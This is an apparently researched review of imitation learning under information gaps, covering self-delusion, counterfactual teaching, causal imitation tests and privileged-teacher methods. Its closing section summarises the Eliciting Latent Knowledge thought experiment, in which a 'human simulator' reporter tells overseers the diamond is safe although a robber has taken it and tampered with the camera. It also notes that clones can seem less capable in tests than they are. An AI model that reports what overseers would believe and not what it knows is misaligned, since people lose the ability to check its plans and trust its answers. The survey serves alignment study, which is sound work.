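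They also varied how noisy the expert and the payouts were. The clone could match the expert only when the expert's choices were noisier than the payouts. This fits the calculation above, in which the expert's choice counted for a factor of 6 and the outcome for only 3. The delusions are worst when the expert is very reliable and the environment is unpredictable. If the expert instead pulled the best arm with probability 0.3, the factor of 6 would fall to about 1.7, and an unrewarded pull would correctly lower the clone's confidence.

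The same failure appeared in three simulated control tasks: a lunar lander whose engine controls might be swapped, a running robot with an unknown target speed, and a four-legged robot with an unknown destination. In each, the ordinary clone did much worse than an otherwise identical clone that could see the hidden variable. But the researchers had added noise to the environments so that the expert's actions would be more informative than the outcomes. The results therefore show that the error can occur in complicated tasks, but not how common it is in practice.

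Clones sometimes repeat themselves for another reason. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes self-delusion from "causal confusion", in which the expert's actions happen to correlate with irrelevant features of earlier situations. That error can occur even if the clone sees everything the expert saw.

### Counterfactual teaching

To obtain a clone that treats its actions as interventions, Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that they call counterfactual teaching. For the boxes, it works as follows:

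1. The trainer places the prize at random and tells the expert where it is, but not the model.
2. The model gives a probability to each action that the expert might take.
3. The model draws its own action from those probabilities and opens that box.
4. The expert says which box they would have opened. The model's loss is −log of the probability that it gave to this choice. The expert's choice then has no further effect on the game.
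5. The model predicts what is in the box that it opened, sees the contents, and receives a second loss for its prediction.

The teaching in step 4 is counterfactual because it concerns an action that nobody took. The teaching in step 5 is factual because the model did open the box. The model keeps its own actions and the observations in memory. In a longer task, steps 2 to 5 repeat.

During this training, the model finds a frog in half the boxes it opens, so it learns to predict the prize with probability ½. If the rules allow a second attempt, the expert names the other box whenever the first contained a frog, and the model learns to switch.

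The method works because the model itself chose the past actions in its memory without knowing z, so they carry no information about z beyond what it had already observed. Ordinary prediction from such histories therefore gives the same answer as treating the actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues prove that the losses are smallest when the model follows the sequential rule above, provided it can represent the best policy.

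The expert has to be present during training because step 4 requires a judgement about situations the model has created. Some of these, such as an open box with a frog in it, never arise when the expert plays alone.

DAgger also has the expert label situations that the learner reaches, but its purpose is to cover situations missing from the recordings. It therefore offers little advantage over plain cloning if the learner can already predict the expert perfectly. Ortega and colleagues argue that when some information is hidden from the learner, it needs the expert's labels even if its predictions are perfect. In the three control tasks, Vuorio and colleagues found that DAgger quickly brought the learner close to the performance of the clone that could see the hidden variable.

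This success is consistent with *RAIL*, where DAgger fell short when the teacher saw more than the student, because expert labels correct only what the learner infers from its own actions. The learner must still work out the hidden information from what it observes, and until it does, training on the labels leads it to guess, as in the lighthouse example.

### Why recordings alone are not enough

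A developer often has only recordings of the expert, who is unavailable or too expensive. Ortega and colleagues describe learning a suitable policy from recordings alone as an open problem, and explain what goes wrong with counterfactual teaching in that case. Suppose the expert opened box 1 in a recording. The model predicts the expert's choice, receives its loss, and then draws its own action, box 2. The recording does not show what was in box 2, so the training game cannot continue.

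If the developer switched to a recording that begins with box 2, the prize would always be in box 2, because that is why the expert opened it. The model would find a prize after every choice and learn the delusion that the training should prevent. More recordings would not help, because the same selection affects all of them. The developer needs some assumption about what the expert knew and how it influenced the expert's choices.

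Vuorio and colleagues offer a partial solution for hidden information that stays fixed throughout each recording. They prove that recordings are sufficient if there are infinitely many, each is infinitely long, and the expert takes every action in every situation infinitely often. In the bandit, the expert pulls each wrong arm 10% of the time. These mistakes make the recordings more useful, because a long enough recording shows how often every arm pays out. The developer can then work out which outcomes go with which best arm, without treating the choice of arm as a clue. In prize-or-frog, the expert never opens the wrong box, so the proof does not apply.

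Their practical method relaxes these conditions by letting the learner act in the environment during training, without the expert. The learner finds out from its own trials how outcomes depend on the hidden variable, and uses this to infer the variable in each recording. The resulting policy matched DAgger in two of the three control tasks and came close in the third.

### When a language model reads its own words

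Each token a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next. The model learned mostly from text written by people, who often knew what they were talking about, so a name stated plainly in that text is good evidence of who wrote a paper. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has to name a paper's author, lacks the information, and writes "Maxwell" at random. The model may then infer from its own sentence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and continue on that basis.

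Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a four-word text. A user supplies the first and third words, x₁ and x₃, and the model writes the second, x₂. An ordinary language model predicts the fourth word from P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃), as though an informed person had written all three. To avoid self-delusion, it would have to use P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃), which takes the content of x₂ into account but does not treat it as evidence of what its writer knew. Counterfactual teaching could in principle produce such a model. But either party might write any given word, so the model would have to learn to handle each word in both cases, as its own and as the user's.

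Ortega and colleagues expect the difference to be small when the observations reveal most of the hidden information. Suppose the clone in the box game can read a label that points to the right box 95% of the time. It opens the labelled box with probability 0.95 and finds the prize in 90.5% of games, but after each choice it is still certain of success. It is therefore overconfident by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 50 when there is no label. If the label is right 99% of the time, the gap is about 2 points. Similarly, a language model summarising a document in its input should be much less overconfident than one answering from memory about an obscure person.

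A model's text can also end up in the web pages used to train its successor. Ortega and colleagues warn that training on this text will only confirm the model's delusions, while Douglas and colleagues recommend retraining a model on its own actions as a cure. The two positions are compatible because Douglas and colleagues include the consequences of the actions in the new training data. Those consequences can correct the model, whereas an unchecked sentence about Maxwell includes no correction.

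Douglas and colleagues tested their proposal on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five changed at random. A small model learned from experts who always knew the full code, and it came to expect its own moves to open the lock too. Fine-tuning the model on its own games, with the failed ones marked as failures, largely removed this false belief. The distance between its predicted probability of success and the true probability fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its accuracy in finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The researchers left experiments on full-scale language models to future work.

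### Experiments in which models see their earlier answers

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the prize-or-frog prediction in a language model. They asked Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then asked for a final answer, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". Some versions of the second question also included advice supposedly from another model. Seeing its own answer should not make a model more confident, because the answer contains no new information about the city.

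Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reduced changes of mind from 32.5% to 13.1%. When there was no advice, the model's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated if its first answer was hidden. If the answer was visible, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high and it never changed its mind.

In another experiment, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed the answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer, so it was not simply copying. This agrees with the limit that Ortega and colleagues set, since the question itself reveals which number is even. But the model still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, even though the task was very easy.

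Self-delusion would explain the extra confidence. Kumaran and colleagues instead attribute it to a drive to stay consistent with earlier commitments, but their main experiment does not separate the two explanations. They also found that opposing advice moved the model about 2.6 times as far as it should have when the first answer was hidden. Self-delusion does not predict this, so at least one other bias must be involved.

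In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later answers. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. They altered the record of the model's previous answers so that a chosen share was wrong. A new answer counted as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell steadily as the share of earlier mistakes rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

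The dictionary was in the input, so the models had all the facts about the task. They might still have been inferring who had written the earlier answers. A long series of mistakes suggests a careless writer, and a model trained to continue text will tend to continue it carelessly. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe the model as drifting towards a personality that makes errors. In this interpretation, the hidden variable is the writer's competence, and the model makes the usual mistake of inferring it from words it takes to be its own.

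Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and removing the earlier history also helped models that do not reason first. The difficulty of each step matters too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models from the same range of sizes added 1 to a counter at each turn, and the counter stayed correct.

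Douglas and colleagues analyse a related error about the actor's future competence. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and a developer then asks it to act as a winner would. Only a third of the winners began with a diamond, because most players who did so later played a heart and lost. The model therefore begins with a heart two times out of three, even though it would win every time if it began with a diamond, because it would then play two more. It chooses its first card as though a random player would choose the others. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games raises the share that begin with a diamond from one third to a half, then two thirds, and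 eventually towards 1.

In ordinary conversations, a simple precaution is to keep a model from seeing all of its earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recorded chats with four models, including GPT-5.2. When each earlier reply was replaced with a one-sentence summary, new replies were often as good or better, as judged by another model. In one case, a user asked the model to change a program's method of plotting data. The model wrote the program correctly when it couldn't see its previous code, but when it could, it carried over a setting that suited only the old method, which caused a bug.

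The improvement does not show that self-delusion caused the errors, because they may come from copying style or from distraction by a long input. Removing the replies also reduced quality slightly, since users sometimes refer to what the model wrote. Treating the replies as interventions instead would let the model use their content without taking them as evidence that their writer knew the facts.

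## When can a less-informed learner still succeed by imitation?

Robots often learn from teachers that see more than they do, and many still perform well. A missing fact does no harm if it doesn't affect the result, or if the learner can infer it from other inputs in time to correct any mistakes. Otherwise the learner needs something besides demonstrations, such as a reward or a teacher that limits its advice to what the learner can follow.

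### A causal test for harmless gaps

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine training a self-driving car on drone footage of a motorway. The footage shows each car's speed and position (x), which the clone will also have. It doesn't show the tail light of the car in front (z), which the human driver watched. It also contains no score for how well anyone drove, so the developer can only try to match the driver's results.

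In the toy version, every variable is 0 or 1. The score is 1 if an odd number of x, the tail light z and the action a equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The driver sees x and z and always picks the action that makes the count odd, so the driver's average score is 1. Given x, z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every policy that uses only x averages 0.5, including one that perfectly clones the driver's behaviour given x.

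To find out in advance whether a gap of this kind matters, the developer can apply a graphical test:

1. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, including quantities that the recordings omit.
2. Erase the arrows that leave the action. Any connection that remains between the action and the result comes from something other than the action's own effects.
3. Look for a set of the clone's inputs that blocks every remaining connection, so that the action and the result are independent once those inputs are fixed.

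If such a set exists, a clone that takes each action as often as the driver does given those inputs will have the same distribution of results as the driver. If no such set exists, the recordings and the diagram together cannot guarantee a match. Zhang and colleagues prove both claims and call the test the π-backdoor criterion.

In the motorway diagram, the tail light has one arrow to the driver's action and another to the result. The connection this creates between action and result survives step 2, and the clone cannot block it without seeing the light, so the test fails. If the light affected the result only through the driver's action, speed and position would be enough to block the remaining connections, and the clone could match the driver. The parcel and lift examples differ in the same way. The correct door determines both where the staff go and whether the delivery succeeds, whereas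 a passing mood that decides which lift they take affects only their choice.

The test always succeeds if the clone receives every input the demonstrator used and nothing else hidden affects the action. Zhang and colleagues present this special case as the causal justification for ordinary behavioural cloning.

The clone should sometimes ignore an available input. Suppose a baker makes a large batch whenever his supplier has cheap flour, which happens on half of all days. A rival across the road does the same with a different supplier, on unrelated days. A day goes well if exactly one of them makes a large batch, so half of the baker's days go well. When both have flour delivered, the vans block the street. A clone that doesn't know the flour price and makes a large batch at random on half of all days also does well half the time. A clone that uses the blocked street as an input always makes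 a large batch when the street is blocked, because the baker did, and makes one on a third of other days. Only a third of its days go well. The blocked street is evidence about the flour price, but using it also links the clone's choice to the rival's. The π-backdoor test would rule this input out.

The developer has to supply the diagram, and a wrong diagram can give a wrong answer. The test also requires imitation to work for every set of probabilities that fits the diagram, so it can rule out imitation in cases where it would work. Zhang and colleagues show that the particular probabilities in the recordings sometimes make imitation possible even when the test rules it out. The test also checks only whether the clone can match the demonstrator. The clone of the delivery staff can't match them, but it could still do much better than guessing if it phoned.

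### The car horn and sequences of actions

A learner that lacks one of the demonstrator's sensors can still imitate successfully if it can infer the missing information from what it observes. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who responds to car horns, and a learner with cameras but no microphone. In their toy model, there may be other cars in front, behind and to the side, and the horn sounds if an odd number of these three places are occupied. A learner that can see in all three directions can work out when the horn is sounding and copy the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, its average score is at most 0.5, compared with the driver's 1.

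Tasks with several actions need a stricter test, because an early mistake can make a later action wrong even if the learner copies that action perfectly. In another of Kumor and colleagues' examples, two coins each land heads (1) or tails (0). The expert sees the first coin and copies its value as the first action. A display then shows 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, and the expert copies the display as the second action. The score is 1 if the two actions and the second coin include an even number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The expert always scores 1. The learner sees the display but neither coin, so it can copy the second action exactly, but its first action matches the first coin only half the time. Its average score is therefore 0.5.

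This case passes an earlier test for sequences of actions, even though imitation fails. Kumor and colleagues instead check the actions from last to first. Before checking each action, they replace all later actions in the diagram with the ones the learner would take based on its own inputs. They prove that imitation can match the expert if every action passes, and that otherwise the diagram and recordings are not enough to guarantee a match.

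A less-informed learner can still succeed by imitation if, for each expert action, it either has the inputs it needs to copy that action or its own later actions make that action irrelevant. Suppose an expert driver chooses a lane for a reason the clone can't observe, but either lane leads to a junction with clear signs. If the clone steers by the signs and ignores which lane it came from, choosing the wrong lane doesn't affect the outcome.

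### Context that the learner can identify over time

In many tasks, the hidden information stays the same throughout, and its effects build up. For example, a walking robot can't observe directly how slippery the floor is, but it can soon infer this from its own slipping. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025) describes a method that relies on this, *Rapid Motor Adaptation*. The teacher in the simulator receives the physical parameters directly, while the student learns to infer them from its past observations.

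*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions under which imitation works for a less-informed learner that remembers everything that has happened in the task so far. The first is that the hidden context is identifiable, meaning that as this history grows, functions of it can stand in for the functions of the context that measure how well the expert does. The second is recoverability, meaning that H, the most performance the expert would lose in total while recovering from one arbitrary mistake, should be much smaller than T, the length of the task.

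They compare on-policy training, in which the learner trains on situations that its own actions lead to, with off-policy training, which uses only recordings of the expert. For an on-policy method such as DAgger, the learner's average loss per step relative to the expert is at most about

(H/T) × Σ ε(t),

where ε(t) measures how far the learner departs from the expert at step t of its own attempts. If the learner eventually identifies the context, ε(t) falls to zero and so does the average loss. Suppose the errors are large at first but add up to only 10 over the whole task, and H = 5. The bound is then 50/T, or 0.5 per step for a task of 100 steps and 0.005 for 10,000 steps.

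The bound for off-policy training is the sum of all the errors, without division by T. An early mistake can therefore affect the average for as long as the task lasts, and Swamy and colleagues prove that this happens in some problems. A clone trained only on recordings is prone to self-delusion, so it may never use the evidence that would correct its first guess.

The researchers tested this on a bandit with five arms, one of which is correct. After each pull, the player receives a signal indicating whether the arm was correct, but the signal is sometimes wrong. Each learner played 2,000 rounds, and the researchers averaged 100 trials for every combination of expert error and signal error. The on-policy learner matched the expert except when the signal error was exactly 50%, where the signal carries no information and no method can succeed. The off-policy learner matched the expert for some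 combinations and failed for others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it kept pulling the arm it had first picked at random, so its average accuracy was still only one fifth after 2,000 rounds.

A learner that mistakes its own pulls for the expert's can still succeed if the signal outweighs the pull as evidence. Suppose the expert pulls the correct arm 80% of the time and each of the others 5%. The learner then treats its own pull as evidence for that arm by a factor of 16. If signals are wrong 10% of the time, a negative signal counts against the arm by a factor of only 9, so the learner stays stuck on a wrong arm. If they are wrong 2% of the time, the factor is 49, and the learner soon moves on.

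Swamy and colleagues also used two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known to the expert. One received only a signal of whether it was above or below the target, and the other saw the target only after 200 steps. Each learner started with 25 recordings, and some could remember the last five observations. Memory gave the off-policy clones more information about the target but made them perform sharply worse. DAgger's performance didn't drop as sharply with memory, and it predicted the expert's actions much better during its own runs. With four training runs per method and five steps of memory, the experiment supports the predicted contrast but doesn't test the limit that the theorem describes.

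The guarantee also applies only to the average over a long task, so it is of little use in a 50-step task if the learner needs 1,000 steps to identify the context.

### Why irreversible mistakes break the guarantee

If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, H is as large as T. The two cancel in the bound, so a longer task no longer reduces the average loss.

Suppose a road forks and the driver cannot turn back. The expert knows which branch leads to the destination, but the learner only finds out from a sign a little way past the fork. The context is identifiable, but even with unlimited on-policy training the learner takes the wrong branch half the time, because it must choose before it sees the sign. If each step on the right road gives a reward of 1 and each step on the wrong road gives 0, the learner averages half a point per step less than the expert, however long the road.

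A learner whose error rate falls towards zero can still fail if its errors are permanent. To prove their result about off-policy training, Swamy and colleagues use a walk along a cliff with no hidden information. At step t, the learner steps over the edge with probability 1/(t + 1). By step 99 this probability is only 1%, but the chance of surviving all 99 steps is ½ × ⅔ × … × 99/100, which is also 1%.

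Identifiability can also fail because the evidence depends on an action the expert never took. Swamy and colleagues assume in their bandit proof that the learner occasionally pulls an arm at random, so it eventually tries them all. This is enough because every pull produces a signal. The delivery clone, by contrast, could learn the right door in advance only by phoning, and neither the recordings nor the staff's corrections include a call.

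### Imitating only where the student can copy the teacher

If the developer can score the results, reinforcement learning can teach the student behaviour that the teacher never showed. The simplest approach is to train by imitation first and by reward afterwards. Weihs and colleagues argue that this can be worse than skipping imitation, because the student has to unlearn what it copied. In the Poisoned Doors task, the safe door needs a ten-digit code with three possible values per digit. A student that has learned to avoid this door would have to return to it and find the right code among 59,049.

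Their method, ADVISOR, decides in each situation how much the student should imitate. A second policy, which they call auxiliary, sees what the student sees and trains by imitation alone. If it predicts the teacher's action well, the student can presumably copy the teacher there. The student's loss in a situation s is

w(s) × imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) × reward loss, with w(s) = e^(−αd(s)),

where d(s) is the distance between the teacher's policy and the auxiliary policy, and α sets how quickly the weight falls. If the teacher always takes a single action, the auxiliary policy gives that action probability p, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher to the auxiliary policy, this simplifies to w = p^α. Take α = 4. In Poisoned Doors the auxiliary policy gives the teacher's door a probability of one third, so the weight on imitation is only 1/81. Where it predicts the teacher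 with probability 0.99, the weight is 0.96.

Weihs and colleagues compared 15 training methods on 13 tasks. The most relevant tasks are mazes in which the student starts in the dark and can switch on the light. The teacher always knows the shortest path and never uses the switch. In the lava mazes, a wrong step ends the attempt. The maximum score is 1, and the table gives the expected score for each group of methods after ten random choices of training settings.

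| Maze | Reward only | Imitation only | Imitation and reward combined | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, light always on | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Lava, switch works permanently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Lava, switch works for one step | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Walls, light always on | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Walls, switch works permanently | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

In the dark, the auxiliary policy can't predict which way the teacher will go, so the student learns mainly from reward and can discover the switch. With the light on, the teacher's path is predictable and the student copies it. The mazes differ in size, so results are comparable only within a row. In a more realistic task, where an agent had to reach a given point in a simulated home, ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of attempts, compared with 79.0% for reward alone and 76.7% for imitation alone. When the agent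 had to find a type of object instead, reward alone did slightly better than ADVISOR, at 31.6% compared with 29.9%.

One weakness Weihs and colleagues point out is that their distance measure can give different weights to situations that look identical to the student. In the parcel example, with α = 4, the weight on imitation is 0.7⁴ = 0.24 when the staff go to the front door and 0.3⁴ = 0.008 when they go to the back, although the student can't tell these parcels apart. The remaining imitation therefore favours the common guess. Weihs and colleagues tested the method mostly on navigation, and say it needs further work on language and on robots that handle objects.

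### Putting a price on exploration

Sometimes the developer has no reward signal. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that learns from people how to pick fruit. A person touches a fruit that looks ripe and leaves it on the branch if it feels hard. The robot has no sense of touch, so it should turn the fruit round to inspect the other side, but no one demonstrates this.

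They illustrate the difficulty with a variant of a standard problem. One of two doors hides gold, worth 10, and the other hides a tiger, which costs 100. An agent can also listen for the tiger at a cost of 1. The expert knows where the gold is and never listens. A clone opens a door at random, for an average return of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. If listening always reveals the tiger, an agent that listens once gets 10 − 1 = 9. (Both figures leave out the small discount that the researchers apply to later rewards.)

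Their method has three stages:

1. Infer from the demonstrations what the expert was trying to achieve, taking into account that the expert knew the hidden context. Opening the door to the gold suggests that gold is good.
2. Specify beliefs about the cost of actions that gather information. The developer chooses a number k, or a distribution over k, and the agent treats the reward for listening as k times the largest possible reward.
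3. Train a policy that maximises the expected reward, given these beliefs and its uncertainty about the context. The training takes place in a simulator.

The second stage is necessary because the recordings are compatible with listening being dangerous or carrying a small or large penalty. Vuorio and colleagues say the problem could not be solved without such prior information. In the tiger problem, the true penalty of 1 for listening corresponds to k = −0.1. When k is close to 1, listening is almost as attractive as finding the gold, and as k falls, the agent behaves more like an ordinary clone.

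How much the agent should listen depends on how reliable listening is. Suppose it correctly hears which door the tiger is behind 85% of the time. After one report, opening the other door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two reports that agree, the chance of being right rises to 97% and the expected value rises to about 6.7. The agent should not open a door after a single report, and it can work this out from the rewards and probabilities without watching anyone else listen.

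In the experiment, agents that placed a higher value on listening listened longer and found the gold more often. But at k = 1, they listened forever and never opened a door. The method also worked in a larger maze that the agent observed as an image. With a suitable k, the agent's return was close to that of an agent trained on a hand-written reward. Without the second stage, the agent began by choosing a door at random.

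A third experiment tested whether the first stage has to account for the expert's knowledge. The expert preferred a route that avoided a penalty, but this route was closed in 90% of cases. A method that ignored the closure inferred that the expert liked the penalised route, and the policy trained on the inferred reward did worse. A method that inferred when the route was closed corrected this error.

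The experiments used exact calculations of the hidden context, which would not be available in a complicated task. The researchers also told the agent which states were suitable for exploration. That list is short for the tiger problem. A developer who wants a clone to ask, check or look things up in ordinary work would have to specify where each action is appropriate and what its downsides are. This is much easier than writing down everything the demonstrator knew, but the developer still has to recognise that the clone may need to explore.

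### Limiting what the teacher gives away

A teacher can also use its knowledge to choose good advice that does not depend on facts the student lacks. *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) develops this approach for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by issuing text commands. Its method, LEAP, starts with a clone and lets it attempt the training tasks. When the clone fails, a teacher model receives the record of the attempt along with hidden information, such as where the objects are, and writes a better reason and action where needed. Fine-tuning on these corrections produces the next student, and the process repeats.

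The teacher is told not to reveal the hidden information. If the student is searching for a phone that the teacher knows is on desk 1, the teacher should not write "the phone is on desk 1". It can write that phones are often on desks, so it makes sense to look there before opening every drawer. The student can use this advice in a new house. Averaged over many houses, such corrections teach the student where phones usually are, which helps it search.

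Choudhury and Sodhi extend the analysis by Swamy and colleagues to show that the student's average reward is at least

teacher's average reward − H × (ε + γ).

Here ε is the distance between the teacher's policy and the best policy available to a student with less information, and γ is the error that remains after training, which shrinks with more rounds. Giving the teacher more information that the student lacks raises the teacher's reward but usually also increases ε. To limit ε, a constrained teacher stays as close as possible to the fully informed teacher while differing from an uninformed one by at most δ. This keeps ε at or below √(2δ). At δ = 0 the student can copy everything but gains nothing from the teacher's extra information, and a larger δ makes the teacher's actions better but harder to copy.

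They tested the trade-off in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds and moves household objects. They gave the teacher five versions of its instructions, each encouraging it to use more of the hidden information than the last. Before any correction, the student solved 65.7% of 134 unfamiliar games. After one round of training, it solved 73.1% with the most restrained teacher, 91% with the middle one and 5.22% with the most open one. The most open teacher recommended correct actions but justified them with facts the student could not know, so its student did far worse than it had without correction.

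With the standard instructions, a small student model, Llama3-8B, reached 91.8% after three rounds, while its teacher, GPT-4o, solved 65.7% without the hidden information. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the student's score rose from 29.4 to 61.8, compared with GPT-4o's 58.4. The gains were smaller on a set of programming tasks, where the 8-billion-parameter student improved from 41.4% to 49.9% but stayed below GPT-4o's 71.3%. A 70-billion-parameter student reached 71.8%.

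In ALFWorld, Llama3-8B was as useful a teacher as GPT-4o. Given access to the hidden information, it trained a copy of itself that lacked this access, and the copy improved from 65.7% to 82.1% and then to 91.8%. This suggests that most of the gain there came from the extra information rather than from GPT-4o's greater ability. Choudhury and Sodhi could only approximate the constraint on the teacher, because they imposed it through instructions and could not read GPT-4o's probabilities.

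### Privileged teachers in 2025 and 2026

Developers keep using informed teachers because the alternatives can be slow. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) cites a controlled comparison on simulated walking and object handling, in which copying an informed expert converged faster than reinforcement learning without the extra information. Some earlier attempts to teach walking by reinforcement learning alone failed completely.

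Researchers who train language models have begun to examine which kinds of information hidden from the student are safe to give a teacher. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, borrows a rule from robotics that such information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives when deployed, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it. This is close to the condition Swamy and colleagues call identifiability. The review therefore ranks information as riskier the more it presupposes the solution, but says the literature only partly supports this ranking.

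By this rule, a complete reference solution is among the riskiest things to give a teacher. Hossain and colleagues tested the parts of a solution separately, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model that continued from failed attempts. The model recovered in 77% of cases with the whole solution, 61% with only the final answer, 51% with only the written reasoning, and 37% with no help. Much of the teacher's advantage thus came from having the answer in advance, which the student has to find.

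Removing the difference in information between teacher and student does not necessarily make the training useful. *DOPD* (2026) compared giving the extra information to the teacher, to the student, and to both. When both had it, the student mostly adapted to having it, and improved less than with ordinary distillation, which used no extra information. Wu and colleagues had found a benefit from giving both the same amount of information, but that benefit roughly offset the harm from giving them unequal amounts. Equal information can prevent the student from learning to guess, but the student still has to learn to work without the extra information.

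### The conditions side by side

The first five rows concern demonstrations and expert corrections alone. The last three concern the methods for cases where these are not enough.

| Condition | If it holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's inputs block every connection between action and result, apart from the action's own effects | A clone that uses those inputs matches the demonstrator's results | The recordings and diagram cannot guarantee a match; the motorway clone scores 0.5 instead of 1 |
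| In a sequence, each action passes this test with the learner's own later actions in place | The clone matches the demonstrator over the whole sequence | An early error can spoil later actions that the clone copies perfectly |
| The history reveals the hidden context | An on-policy learner can come to act as the expert does | The learner goes on guessing |
| The learner can recover from mistakes at limited cost | Early mistakes stop mattering to the average in a long task | One wrong guess can cost the learner the rest of the task |
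| Training includes situations that the learner's own actions create | The learner can use feedback to correct its guesses | It may repeat its first guess indefinitely, as in the five-armed bandit |
| The developer can score results during training | ADVISOR can find useful actions that the teacher never showed | The developer must state what exploration costs |
| The developer knows where exploration is possible and roughly what it costs | The method of Vuorio and colleagues can learn to gather information without a reward signal | The agent may explore too little, or never stop |
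| The student could have predicted the teacher's advice from its own information, at least roughly | The student can improve on an uninformed teacher, as in ALFWorld | Correct advice can make the student worse; success fell from 65.7% to 5.22% |

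## What goes wrong when the model knows more than the human?

The clone acts as the human would and ignores what else it knows. Suppose the delivery firm hires new staff who don't know which door each tenant uses, while the model has learned this from a directory. If the staff phone about every parcel and follow the tenant's answer, the clone does the same and pays 1 per parcel for information it already has. If the staff instead take every parcel to the front door without phoning, so does the clone, and it goes to the wrong door 30% of the time.

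Write y for what the model knows and the human does not. Since y had no influence on the human, the recorded actions in situation x have the same frequencies whatever y is. The ideal clone therefore learns

π(a|x,y) = π_human(a|x),

and y drops out. (This assumes that y is unrelated to anything else that influenced the human.) Since the clone has every input that the demonstrator used, its results match the demonstrator's too.

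In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, Gao describes this clone as collecting information and then discarding it, so its decision is "as dumb as the human's". He considers cloning a human who knows less than the model generally less dangerous than cloning one who knows more, though it wastes resources and may lead people to underestimate the model. The parcel costs allow a rough check of his view.

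| Who knows the door | What the staff do | Clone's average cost | Best the clone could do | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the staff | Go straight to the right door | 4.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Only the clone | Phone every time | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Only the clone | Always use the front door | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Gao's judgement fits the second row, where the humans know that they don't know and act cautiously. In the third row they guess, and the avoidable loss is almost as large as in the original problem. But in both rows the clone does no worse than its demonstrators, so a firm that accepted the staff's error rate gets no more errors than it expected. In the original problem, the firm's error rate rose from zero to 42%.

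The misleading effect on developers is harder to estimate. A developer who tests the third clone finds that it is right 70% of the time and concludes that it contains no information about the tenants. Another user might then get the right doors from it with a different prompt or a little more training, which would show that the system is more capable than its tests indicated. The clone also can't help a manager find out which parcels went astray, because it will answer as the staff would. This matters more when people rely on a model's answers to decide whether its plans are safe.

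### Human simulators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines the case where the model knows more than the human. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating locks, traps and other machinery. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera would show after a given sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a robber take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still shows it. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

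The developer would like to ask whether the diamond is still there. So the developer adds a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions. People can supply correct answers only for simple cases, so the reporter trains on those. Two quite different reporters would pass this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. It looks for the diamond's position in that picture and answers that the robber has it.
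- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and answers that the diamond is on its pedestal.

The human simulator is the ideal clone of the person who answered the questions, with the predictor's extra knowledge in place of y. Human mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people answer 1,000 questions and get 10 wrong, and the direct translator's method doesn't identify which ones. Its loss is smallest when it gives the true answer a probability of 99%, which makes the total about 56 in natural logarithms. A human simulator that also predicts the mistakes can bring its loss close to zero.

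If people make no mistakes, the two reporters give the same answers in training and so have the same loss, which means the data do not favour either one. Christiano and colleagues concede that direct translation may be more natural for a network to learn, since the predictor already models the scene. They do not claim that the simulator is more likely, but they reject any training strategy for which they can describe a plausible failure, and the simulator is one. Better cameras or more attentive people would help for a time, but a sufficiently capable system could find plans that deceive them too.

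### Imitative generalisation

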